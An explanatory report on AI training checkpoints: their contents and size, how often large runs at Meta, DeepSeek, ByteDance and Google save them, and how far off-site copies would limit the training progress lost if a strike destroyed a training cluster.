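# How checkpoints and off-site copies limit the AI training progress a strike can destroy

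## What is a checkpoint, and what would a strike on a training cluster destroy?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything an AI training run needs to resume from a given moment. Developers train large AI models on clusters, which are sets of linked accelerator chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs), usually at one site. In a large cluster, some chip or server breaks down every day, often every hour, and developers save checkpoints so that they lose only some recent work when this happens. Deliberate destruction of a cluster is much rarer, but if a recent checkpoint survives at a distant site, the developer loses the machines but only a small part of the training progress.

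In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, by means ranging from covert tampering with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. A year later, drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*.

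### How a training run proceeds

These models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes of the network. Each weight is a number, and the largest models have trillions of them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions become good.

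Training adjusts the weights in steps, and *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens in each one. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of training examples through the network and compute the loss, a number that measures how far off the predictions were. In the backward pass, they compute the gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the gradients to move every weight a little in a direction that should lower the loss, and the next step begins with a new batch.

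Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a step takes around 20 seconds on a Meta cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. At that pace, an uninterrupted 90-day run would complete just under 390,000 steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a developer cannot skip steps or run them in parallel. More chips can make each step faster or let it process more data, but the steps must still run in order. Redoing lost steps therefore takes calendar time as well as money.

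Pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms. A strike is therefore unlikely to destroy more than roughly nine months of progress on a single run.

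Weights are only part of what the run carries from one step to the next. Most developers of large language models use the optimizer Adam or a relative of it, and Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out a correction that matters only in the first steps, a weight w with gradient g changes as follows:

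m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far weights move, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constants β₁ and β₂ are just below 1, so old gradients fade slowly from the averages. A weight moves quickly if its gradients keep pointing the same way and hardly moves if they swing back and forth. With β₂ at 0.999, a common default, v reflects roughly the last thousand steps.

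These averages are the optimizer state. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, call it essential to a successful restart and note that it takes up most of a checkpoint. A developer who saved only the weights would still have most of what the model had learned. But the run would not continue exactly as before, and it might be unstable until the optimizer had rebuilt its averages.

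### What a checkpoint saves

During training, the current weights and optimizer state exist only in the working memory of the chips and servers, which is erased when the power fails. The training software splits this state across thousands of GPUs, and in the usual, synchronous form of training, all of them must be working at once. Salpekar and colleagues explain that if one GPU or server fails, every other one goes back to the last checkpoint. They estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Without a checkpoint, the first failure would return such a run to random weights, and the run would be unlikely ever to get through its first hour.

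Meta's own system tolerates failures better. It runs 10 to 20 replicas of the model side by side, and a failed replica can fetch the current state from a healthy one while the others keep training. This protects against a broken server and perhaps against the loss of one building, since the replicas are spread across several nearby buildings. But all the replicas are held in working memory, so a power failure across the whole site would erase them together. To allow a restart after such a loss, the system also saves the state to persistent storage every 100 steps.

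Besides the weights and optimizer state, a full checkpoint records the position in the training data, so that the resumed run neither skips a batch nor trains on it twice. It also records the seeds of the random number generators, the run's settings and the learning rate schedule. Together, these make up the training state. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on tasks and learns from scores. A separate set of workers generates the practice attempts while the learner updates the weights. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these two groups hold different states and may get out of sync, so recovery has to resynchronize them.

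A checkpoint can restore a run only if all its fragments are present and come from the same step. The weights and optimizer state change only at the update, as Maurya and colleagues observe, so the software can copy a matching set out of the chips during the forward and backward passes, while the computation continues. Getting all the fragments to a distant site takes longer, and the developer has no usable copy of that checkpoint there until the last one arrives.

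Developers built checkpointing to handle routine problems in training. During 54 days of training Llama 3, a Meta language model, the job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unexpected, according to figures that Han and colleagues cite. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists recovery and debugging as the purposes of Meta's checkpoints. Developers also use checkpoints to return to an earlier point when training becomes unstable. None of these uses requires a copy in another city, so frequent checkpointing alone doesn't show that a run could survive a strike.

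### Where the copy sits

Checkpoints can be stored in three kinds of place. A node-local copy stays in the memory or on the drives of the training servers, on the server that produced it or a neighbouring one. Shared storage is a separate system that serves the whole cluster, usually on the same site. An off-site copy is a complete, restorable checkpoint kept far enough away to survive the loss of the cluster's site.

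Han and colleagues sort failures by how much they take down with them. When only the software crashes, the server's memory is intact and the job can restart from it. When a server breaks, whatever was in its memory is gone, but a copy in a neighbouring server survives. A rack failure, such as a power cut to one cabinet of servers, can take out both, because their system deliberately puts the neighbour's copy in the same rack to save time on the network. They accept this because rack failures are rare and a further copy sits in persistent storage. Adding the loss of the whole site to their scheme gives the following picture, for node-local copies held in memory:

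| Where the copy sits | Software crash | One server breaks | One rack loses power | Whole site destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node-local, same server | survives | lost | lost | lost |
| Node-local, neighbouring server | survives | survives | lost if in the same rack | lost |
| Shared storage on the site | survives | survives | survives | lost |
| Off-site copy | survives | survives | survives | survives |

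Papers on checkpointing often use "remote" storage to mean storage separate from the training servers. Han and colleagues' examples include Lustre and Ceph, storage systems that commonly run in the same data centre as the cluster. A checkpoint in "remote persistent storage" may therefore be only one hall away, where a strike on the data centre could destroy it too.

The term "disaster recovery" can also be misread. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) that it typically saved checkpoints to its shared storage system every five minutes, so a hardware failure would erase only the last five minutes of progress. That limit holds only if the storage system survives. For site-wide events such as fires, earthquakes and hurricanes, Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* concludes that copies in the memory of other chips are not enough and that developers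 need checkpoints in remote storage. That storage must also be off-site to survive such events.

### Progress and capacity

A strike on a training cluster destroys both progress and capacity. The lost progress is the training done since the newest surviving checkpoint was saved, and the developer has to repeat it. Checkpoints can't restore the lost capacity, which is the chips, buildings and power supply that the strike destroyed.

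Suppose a strike destroys an entire site at the end of day 60 of a training run planned for 90 days on 100,000 chips. If the developer kept no copy, it loses all 60 days of progress and has to start again from random weights. The same is true if the only copy was in the same building, even if it was made a minute before the strike, though that copy would survive a smaller attack that spared the storage room. If a complete copy 1,000 km away captured the run as it stood six hours before the strike, the developer loses six hours of progress and has 30 days and six hours of training left. The distant copy cuts the lost progress from 144 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) to 600,000.

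The strike destroys the 100,000 chips in all three cases. If the developer has an equal cluster standing idle elsewhere, the distant copy lets the run finish about a month after the strike, compared with three months for a run that starts over. If the only available cluster is half the size and proportionally slower, those times become about two months and six months. With no other cluster, the run cannot resume or start over until the developer buys, builds or borrows one. That wait can be long. The Amazon sites that drones hit in March were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

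The loss of capacity is easy to overlook because ordinary recovery relies on nearly all of the cluster surviving. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full synchronous restart at Meta's scale takes about ten minutes, with a few spare GPUs on standby to replace broken ones. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs, housed in 125,000 servers, would need only 480 spare servers to cover routine failures, well under one per cent of the total. Nobody keeps a whole spare cluster on standby, although a large company may have other clusters it could reassign.

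Even then, the saved state has to fit the new machines. The fragments in a checkpoint follow the layout of the cluster that wrote them, and a replacement cluster may have a different number of chips. Some systems can handle this, such as WeChat-YATT, which can resume training from a checkpoint on a cluster with a different number of GPUs. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes this system and concludes more generally that preserving progress is useful only if the state can be restored on the resources left after the interruption.

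The six hours in the example were an assumption, and most of what follows depends on the realistic figure. Checkpoint size determines how much data must be sent to the other site. The checkpoint interval is the time between one checkpoint and the next written to the same place, and a run may have a short interval for node-local copies and a much longer one for off-site copies. Replication lag is the time from the moment in training that a checkpoint captures until its off-site copy is complete. A longer interval or lag makes the newest surviving copy older when the strike comes. The distance between the sites affects whether any copy survives, because a second site close enough to be hit in the same attack, or to share the power grid, may go down with the first.

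## How large is a frontier checkpoint?

A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters (also called weights) takes up about 14 terabytes (TB). That fits on one large hard drive, and a 100-gigabit-per-second line could carry it in about 20 minutes. The number of bytes per parameter varies little between models, so anyone who knows a model's parameter count can estimate the size of its checkpoint.

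### Fourteen bytes per parameter

Most developers train in mixed precision. The chips do the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each and are faster to compute with, but they do the update with 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes. The update needs the extra precision because a single step usually changes a weight by a tiny fraction of its value, which a 16-bit number would often round away. Thousands of small changes that should add up would then leave the weight unchanged. So the software keeps a second, 32-bit copy of every weight, applies the update to that copy, and rounds the result to get the working weights for the next step.

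With Adam and its two running averages, m and v, each parameter adds the following to a checkpoint:

2 (working weight) + 4 (full-precision copy) + 4 (m) + 4 (v) = 14 bytes

At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, would take up 5.7 TB. A model with one trillion parameters would need 14 TB, and one with ten trillion would need 140 TB. The rest of the training state adds little to the size. Maurya and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter model whose weights and optimizer state took up 95 gigabytes (GB), while random seeds, settings and other records took up about 40 megabytes.

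Some sources use 16 bytes per parameter and others 12, mostly because they count different things. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, gets 16 by including 2 bytes for each gradient. That total is correct for memory during training, but a checkpoint taken between steps doesn't need the gradients because the next backward pass computes new ones. *FP8-LM* (2023) also gets 16, with 4 bytes each for the full-precision weight, the gradient and the two averages. One way to get 12 is to leave out the working weights, which the software can recreate by rounding the full-precision copy. NVIDIA instead gets 12 by counting the working weights, the averages and 2-byte gradients, but no full-precision copy. Using 12 or 16 instead of 14 changes the estimate by about 14 per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many parameters the leading models have.

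Reported sizes fit the 14-byte rule well. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, reported 2.3 TB for its full checkpoint, where the rule predicts 2.46 TB. The gap seems to come from units. BigScience put the 16-bit weights at 329 GB, which is the size of 176 billion 2-byte numbers if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes instead of a billion. In decimal units, 2.3 TB becomes 2.5 TB, and the checkpoint BigScience later published as *bloom-optimizer-states* occupies 2.51 TB. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports 13.8 TB for a trillion-parameter model.

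Other published figures are weaker evidence. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives 2.3 TB for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but calculates it from much the same accounting. The industry consortium MLCommons lists 15 TB for the trillion-parameter model in its storage benchmark, while OpenSFS (2026) lists 18 TB for the same model. Neither figure describes a real training run, because the model is extrapolated from the Llama 3 family.

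### Total parameters, not chips or data

Adding chips to a run doesn't make its checkpoint larger. Large runs use data parallelism, in which groups of chips each hold the whole model and process different examples. The groups combine their gradients before each update, so they all end the step with identical weights and only one group's copy needs to be saved. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, found this pattern in the storage traffic of 40 large training runs, where the bandwidth needed per GPU fell as models and clusters grew. A developer who moves the same model from 10,000 chips to 100,000 still has the same 14 TB to copy, but losing an hour of progress now wastes ten times as many GPU-hours. Off-site copies therefore protect more computation per terabyte copied as clusters grow.

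More training data doesn't enlarge the checkpoint either. The number of weights stays the same throughout training, and the checkpoint records only the run's position in the data. The data is stored separately, and Lockwood estimates its size at dozens of terabytes for leading text models. A replacement site would also need the data, but it changes little during a run, so the developer can copy it there in advance.

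A checkpoint's size depends on the model's total parameter count, which can be far higher than the number of parameters in use at any moment. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such models, whose weights anyone can download. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Different tokens use different experts, so training adjusts all of them and the checkpoint has to include them all. At 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint is 22.4 TB. Counting only the active parameters would wrongly give 0.7 TB.

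For this model, though, 14 bytes per parameter is probably too many, because DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. If DeepSeek stores that average in 32 bits, the total drops to about 10 bytes per parameter and the checkpoint to 16 TB. Muon seems to be spreading. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adopts a variant of it, citing supporting results from two other recent models, GLM 5 and Kimi K3. It keeps Adam only for a few kinds of parameter, such as normalisation weights and biases.

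The table applies both rules, and also gives the size of the 16-bit weights on their own.

| Model | Total parameters | Full checkpoint at 14 bytes (Adam) | Full checkpoint at 10 bytes (leaner optimizer state) | Weights only, at 2 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 2.5 TB | 1.8 TB | 0.35 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 4.0 TB | 2.8 TB | 0.57 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 5.7 TB | 4.1 TB | 0.81 TB |
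| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 9.4 TB | 6.7 TB | 1.3 TB |
| Hypothetical | 1 trillion | 14 TB | 10 TB | 2 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 22.4 TB | 16 TB | 3.2 TB |
| Hypothetical | 10 trillion | 140 TB | 100 TB | 20 TB |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders can only guess how large those models' checkpoints are. Lockwood analysed storage traffic from 931 training jobs on 22 clusters at four cloud providers in a 2026 talk, *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*. He inferred model sizes of 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters from the checkpoint sizes, at about 14 bytes per parameter, so the largest checkpoints in his sample were around 18 TB. The sample may not include the biggest closed models. The table's ten-trillion-parameter row allows for them but doesn't describe any known model.

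### What can shrink a checkpoint

The best-tested way to shrink a checkpoint is to store the optimizer state less precisely. DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 with both of Adam's averages in 16 bits and the main copy of the weights in 32. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that this caused no observable loss of performance. It saves 4 bytes per parameter, which again leaves about 10. NVIDIA's training software can store each average in a single byte, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). A developer who did that and left out the working weights would need only 6 bytes per parameter.

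It is hard to go much lower without harming the run. *FP8-LM* found that the average of the gradients can be stored in 8 bits, but that the average of their squares and the main weights need more precision. *M+Adam* (2026) includes a variant of Adam that also comes to 6 bytes per parameter. It keeps the main weights in 16 bits and uses a special rounding rule to stop small updates from vanishing. Lower precision might therefore cut a trillion-parameter checkpoint from 14 TB to between 6 and 10 TB.

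Lossless compression, which preserves every bit, shrinks a checkpoint only slightly because the bytes of trained weights look nearly random. NVIDIA measured compression ratios of 1.14 to 1.18 for full checkpoints of small models, including one with 3 billion parameters, and extrapolated to larger ones. At those ratios, a 14 TB checkpoint would shrink to about 12 TB.

Saving only what has changed since an earlier checkpoint looks far more powerful, with Peng and colleagues reporting a 16-fold reduction for BitSnap. Their method starts from a complete base copy. For each later checkpoint it stores one bit per parameter to mark whether the working weight has changed, plus 2 bytes for every weight that has. For n parameters, c of which have changed, the reduction is:

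2n / (n/8 + 2c)

If no weights have changed, this gives 16. If 15 per cent have changed, as happened between training steps 500 and 501 of a small model called GPT-2 Medium, it gives 4.7. Peng and colleagues came close to 16 only in the first step after the base copy, and got 8 or more over the next ten steps. Off-site copies might be hundreds of steps apart, so many more weights would change between them and the saving would be smaller.

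The 16-fold figure also covers only the working weights, which are 2 of the 14 bytes per parameter. For the other 12, Peng and colleagues round each number to 8 bits and report a 2-fold reduction. Together, the two methods leave 2/16 + 12/2 = 6.1 bytes per parameter, so the whole checkpoint shrinks about 2.3 times. When they resumed GPT-2 Medium from the rounded state, the loss was off by about 4.5 per cent. They measured processing times on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they tested recovery only on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million and is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. A developer would want much better evidence before trusting a months-long run to this method.

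*LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger reduction, of up to 22.6 times. A language model is a stack of layers, some of which change faster than others, so LayerCheck saves a layer only when its weights have drifted far enough since its last save. After a failure, it combines the newest saved version of each layer, even though the layers come from different training steps. Sun and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning (further training) finished models of about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a single server with eight GPUs. When they interrupted and restarted training of the 7-billion-parameter model, its final loss was within 0.54 per cent of that of an uninterrupted run.

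The 22.6-fold figure comes from a stress test that allowed a save at every step and compared LayerCheck with LowDiff, another method that saves changes. The gain over ordinary practice is much smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter model, LayerCheck wrote 1,205 GB over 1,692 steps, which equals about 11 full checkpoints of 106.6 GB, or one every 150 steps. LayerCheck spreads the writing more evenly, which could help on a slow line to a distant site. But that site would still have to store every layer, so the restorable copy is no smaller. The method may also do less well in pre-training, where weights usually change faster than in fine-tuning.

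Of the methods for shrinking a checkpoint, only more compact optimizer states have been used in a training run comparable to a frontier run. They cut its size by less than half, and a developer that can afford 100,000 chips can easily store 14 TB anyway.

### Copies of the weights alone

A developer can make a smaller copy by saving only the 16-bit working weights, which take one seventh of the space of a full checkpoint, or 2 TB for a trillion parameters. This copy is enough to run the model, fine-tune it or continue training it with a fresh optimizer. It lacks only the optimizer's two running averages and the extra digits of the full-precision weights. Saving the weights in 32 bits would keep those digits and take only 4 TB.

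Without the optimizer state the run cannot continue exactly as before, but a developer who has just lost a cluster might accept restarting the optimizer. Adam's averages would then start again from zero. Adam corrects for this, but the averages would at first be based on very few gradients, so the developer would probably lower the learning rate and raise it again gradually. When β₂ is 0.999, the average of the squared gradients regains 95 per cent of its normal weight after about 3,000 steps, which would take about 17 hours at the 20 seconds per step of Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster. Many large runs set β₂ to 0.95, which reduces this to 60 steps, or 20 minutes. The model keeps learning during this period, though less efficiently, so the developer should lose less progress than a full 17 hours or 20 minutes of training.

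Restarts from damaged checkpoints can go worse than this arithmetic implies. Peng and colleagues warn that compressing checkpoints by up to 70 times can make the loss jump when training resumes, and that the run may need hundreds or thousands of steps to recover. A thousand steps on the Meta cluster take five and a half hours, or about 560,000 GPU-hours. These cases involve damage to the weights as well as the averages, so they are an imperfect guide to restarting from intact weights. Still, by either estimate, restarting from weights alone would probably set a run back by hours or perhaps a day, whereas starting over would take months. A weights-only copy would therefore greatly limit the damage from losing a site, though it is a poor substitute for a full checkpoint in daily operation.

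### What reinforcement-learning runs must save besides

In reinforcement learning, the size of the learner's checkpoint follows the same rule as in pre-training. The workers that generate practice attempts use the learner's weights, so they add nothing that has to be saved. Some methods also train a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going, and the checkpoint must include its weights and optimizer state. If this network is as large as the main model, the checkpoint doubles in size. Many methods also use frozen models, for example to score the attempts. Only the weights of these models have to be saved, and the developer can copy them off-site once because they never change.

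The attempts themselves take up little space. At 4 bytes per token, 10,000 unfinished attempts of a million tokens each come to 40 GB, less than a third of one per cent of a trillion-parameter checkpoint. It is harder to save the software environments in which a model practises using tools, such as a half-finished coding project on a virtual machine. A developer could restart those attempts, which would waste the computing time already spent on them but leave the model's weights untouched.

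A late stage of training may also depend on several models at once. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then trained a single model to imitate them. To resume that last stage after a strike, DeepSeek would need a full checkpoint of the single model and the weights of every finished specialist. For V4-Pro, each specialist's weights would take up to 3.2 TB.

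## How often do large training runs save, and where do the copies sit?

Large training runs commonly save a checkpoint to shared storage every half hour to two hours. Some developers also keep a much newer copy, often only one training step old, in the memory or on the drives of the training servers. The shared storage is usually on the same site as the servers, so a strike could destroy both copies along with the chips. Developers make off-site copies on a separate schedule, which can't be worked out from the published checkpoint intervals.

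### 85,000 checkpoints on one vendor's storage

The largest public dataset comes from VAST, a company that sells storage systems for AI clusters. In October 2025 Lockwood, who works there, analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints that 40 training runs had written to VAST's systems on 18 clusters. Each run used more than 1,024 GPUs, and the models ranged from 45 billion to over a trillion parameters.

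One of these runs, which trained a model of about 800 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes, and the median checkpoint took 3.6 minutes to write. The run was therefore writing checkpoints about 9 per cent of the time, while training continued. This share was below 10 per cent in almost all of the 40 runs. The runs wrote at 50 to 200 GB per second, with no clear link between speed and model size.

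A checkpoint is usable only once its last fragment has arrived, so the newest complete copy can be more than 40 minutes old even if the run saves every 40 minutes. If writing begins as soon as the software captures the state, that copy is 3.6 minutes old when it is completed and 43.6 minutes old just before the next one is finished. A failure at a random moment would then erase about 24 minutes of training on average, if the developer had to restart from shared storage.

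VAST's customers did not tell it how large their models were, so Lockwood used a clustering method to sort the checkpoints into runs and inferred each model's size from the 14-byte rule. By that rule, a checkpoint of the 800-billion-parameter model is about 11.2 TB. Lockwood estimates the uncertainty in the model sizes at about 15 per cent, but it would be larger if the developer used an optimizer that stores less data per parameter. At 10 bytes per parameter, the same 11.2 TB would mean a model of 1.1 trillion parameters. This hardly matters for off-site copying, since the developer has to send the same number of bytes either way.

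The sample covers only VAST's own systems at cloud providers, so it probably misses most training at companies that build their own storage, such as Google and Meta. VAST also has a commercial interest in the results. Lockwood's conclusion that even trillion-parameter models need only modest write bandwidth suits a company whose systems may read much faster than they write. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a VAST system that reads at up to 700 GB per second and writes at up to 250. VAST's commercial interest gives less reason to doubt the checkpoint intervals, which are just the times between arriving checkpoints.

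A bigger limitation is that VAST cannot see what happens inside the training servers. Lockwood infers that developers save checkpoints often to the servers' own drives and copy only some of them to shared storage. That is plausible, but a developer who saved only to shared storage, once every 40 minutes, could produce the same traffic.

Lablup, a South Korean software company, describes a run that seems to have worked this way. It trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 480 GPUs in late 2025. Over 55 days, the run wrote 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each to shared storage. The median interval between checkpoints was 133.5 minutes for most of the training. It rose to 199 minutes when the developers moved to longer texts, which slowed each step, and fell to 81.5 minutes in the last phase. Lablup examined 23 runs that ended abnormally and counted all work since the last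 checkpoint on shared storage as lost, an average of 59 minutes. That accounting makes sense only if the training servers held no newer copy that the developers could use.

Solar Open's developers also seem to have kept many of their old checkpoints. Data on the storage system grew by about 510 TB in those 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints, and that is enough for nearly 400 at 1.3 TB each. But they were all on one system, which was almost certainly in the same data centre as the training servers, since a dedicated network connected them. If nobody had copied any checkpoints elsewhere, a strike that destroyed this system would have left the developers with nothing to resume from.

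### Why the freshest copies stay in the training servers

A training server, or node, usually holds eight GPUs and several drives. When a GPU has a memory error or a network link drops briefly, the job stops but the drives keep their data. Lockwood cites a study by Meta's Llama team, which found that the loss of a whole node caused only 5 per cent of the failures in the Llama 3 405B run. If that share applies to the run's 419 unexpected stops, Meta lost a node about 21 times in 54 days, or once every two and a half days. A developer that lost nodes at the same rate and saved to shared storage every 40 minutes would lose less than 1 per cent of its training time to these failures, so it would have little reason to save there more often.

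Other clusters show roughly similar shares, although each developer classifies failures differently. Lablup quotes figures from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which unreachable machines made up 6 per cent of failures. On Solar Open's cluster, they made up 2 of 17 failures. For a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 4.4 per cent of interruptions to the servers' drives and another 18 per cent to a category that mixes drive and GPU faults. Even if every fault in that category was a drive fault, drives caused less than a quarter of the interruptions.

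A node-local checkpoint can be incomplete even when the drives are intact, because operators often replace a faulty server with a spare that lacks the old server's fragment of the checkpoint. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used training library, therefore advises developers who save locally to share each node's state with other nodes and to keep backing up to persistent storage.

In a PyTorch test with Llama 3 405B on 432 GPUs, saving a checkpoint to the nodes themselves took about 47 seconds, while saving one to Google Cloud Storage, an online storage service, took 126 to 135 seconds. With PyTorch's optimised software, training paused for only about two seconds in either case, because the rest of the save ran in the background.

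Some developers save checkpoints only locally and accept the risk of losing them. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run that saved 923 GB checkpoints to the training node's own drive instead of the shared file system. Each save took about 70 seconds, but the checkpoint would be lost if the operators replaced the node. The run also exported 16-bit weights, about 225 GB at a time, for evaluating and serving the model. Exports like these might be useful after a strike, because a developer that tests its unfinished models on a cluster in another city will already have recent weights there, even if nobody sent them as a backup.

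ByteDance has done more than most to protect checkpoints kept on the training servers themselves. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save the training state after every step. Each server keeps its own part of that state in ordinary memory and on its drives, and sends a second copy to another server while the network is idle. In benchmarks on up to 16,384 GPUs, saving at every step slowed training by less than 1 per cent. ByteDance has used the system in production, including for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

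The system puts the second copy on a server outside the first server's group, because operators who suspect a fault may remove a whole group at once when finding the broken server would take too long. Wan and colleagues also wanted recovery to stop depending on remote storage, which had faults too. ByteDance recorded 1,104 errors in its distributed file system in three months.

These copies protect against small failures. Wan and colleagues assume that servers usually fail independently and that simultaneous failures are extremely rare. Their restart tests used clusters of up to 1,024 servers, and the worst case was a broken network switch that took out 32 of them. A strike could destroy all 1,024 at once, including the servers that held the second copy.

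### How Google recovers from memory

Google can recover a large run without reading a checkpoint from storage. It trained Gemini Ultra, the largest first-generation Gemini model, on pods of 4,096 TPUs in several data centres. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google used data parallelism across the pods, so the run always contained several identical copies of the model state. When hardware failed, Google restored the affected part from an intact copy in the memory of other chips.

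Google adopted this method because it thought periodic saves to storage would waste too much time at such a scale. It tracks the loss using goodput, the share of elapsed time a job spends computing useful new steps. Goodput for its largest training jobs rose from 85 per cent to 97 per cent.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several pods of 8,960 TPUs, again in more than one data centre. If some chips fail, the run continues without that slice of the cluster at about 97 per cent of its normal speed instead of waiting for repairs. Each interruption delays training by tens of seconds, down from ten minutes or more. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports goodput of 93 per cent and notes that the first Gemini's goodput of 97 per cent came from a smaller run.

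Google's run spans several data centres. If each held a complete copy of the training state and they were far enough apart, an attack on one would leave an almost current copy in the memory of another, and the lost progress might be a single step. But "several data centres" can also mean neighbouring buildings, as it does in Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, and an attack or power cut could affect them all. Google would also have to keep the surviving chips running and their memory intact while it reorganised the job. In the first Gemini generation, one program directed the whole run, and a strike could have hit the site where it was running.

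Copies in memory can't fully replace stored checkpoints. Chips sometimes compute wrong results without reporting an error, and the mistakes spread to every copy when the groups of chips combine their gradients. Google expected such events to affect Gemini Ultra's training every week or two. On its earlier large runs, finding the faulty machines could take many hours, and Google then had to go back and repeat many steps that might be corrupt. That required an older state than the one in the chips' memory, so Google must have saved some checkpoints elsewhere, presumably in storage.

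### Published intervals and the places they refer to

Several sources put the interval between saves to shared storage at about half an hour. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes as typical, citing reports by Meta and by ByteDance on MegaScale, an earlier training system. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes or 100 training steps as examples of intervals for remote storage. Meta's 100,000-GPU system saves every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

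A much shorter interval between saves, four minutes, is sometimes given for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained in 2024. Epoch AI calculated this as the best interval for that run, based on how often the hardware failed and how long a save took. The calculation doesn't show how often Meta actually saved.

DeepSeek, by contrast, reports saving every five minutes in its own runs. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* explains that the software first copies the state from the GPUs to the servers' ordinary memory, then writes it to shared storage in the background. Each server can write more than 10 GB per second, so a save finishes within seconds. A large developer can therefore save to shared storage far more often than every half hour if it builds storage that is fast enough.

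The table lists each interval with the place it refers to.

| Run or system | Parameters | Chips | Interval | Where that copy sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | up to 16,384 | about 30 minutes, according to Zhao and colleagues | shared storage |
| DeepSeek, Fire-Flyer (2024) | various | various | typically 5 minutes | shared storage |
| Unnamed VAST customer (2025) | about 800 billion | more than 1,024 | 40 minutes | shared storage |
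| Solar Open (2025) | 102 billion | 480 | 133.5 minutes for most of the run | shared storage |
| Meta, 100,000-GPU system (2026) | 70 to 900 billion active | about 98,000 | 100 steps, or about 33 minutes | persistent storage outside the training servers |
| Meta, same system | 70 to 900 billion active | about 98,000 | every step | memory of the other replicas |
| ByteDance benchmark (2025) | 256 billion | 16,384 | every step | memory and drives of the training servers |
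| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | undisclosed | several pods of 8,960 | every step | memory of other chips |

The every-step rows for Meta and Google refer to the replicas' live state, whereas ByteDance's system makes a separate copy at every step. Zhao and colleagues built a similar system that stores each step's copy in neighbouring servers' memory, but they tested it on only 128 GPUs.

Model size explains little of the variation in the table. The run with the longest interval had the smallest model, and its saves took well under a minute. Lablup calculates that Solar Open's developers waited about three times too long between checkpoints for most of the run. An outsider who knew only a model's size and number of chips could not work out how old its newest checkpoint was.

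### How much of this would survive a strike?

How much progress a strike destroys depends on what it damages. If it only cut the power, a developer with ByteDance's system might lose only a few steps, because the system keeps copies on its drives. The VAST customer with the 40-minute interval would lose at most 44 minutes. If the strike burned the halls with the training servers but spared the storage, the VAST customer would still lose at most 44 minutes of progress, but it would need other machines to continue.

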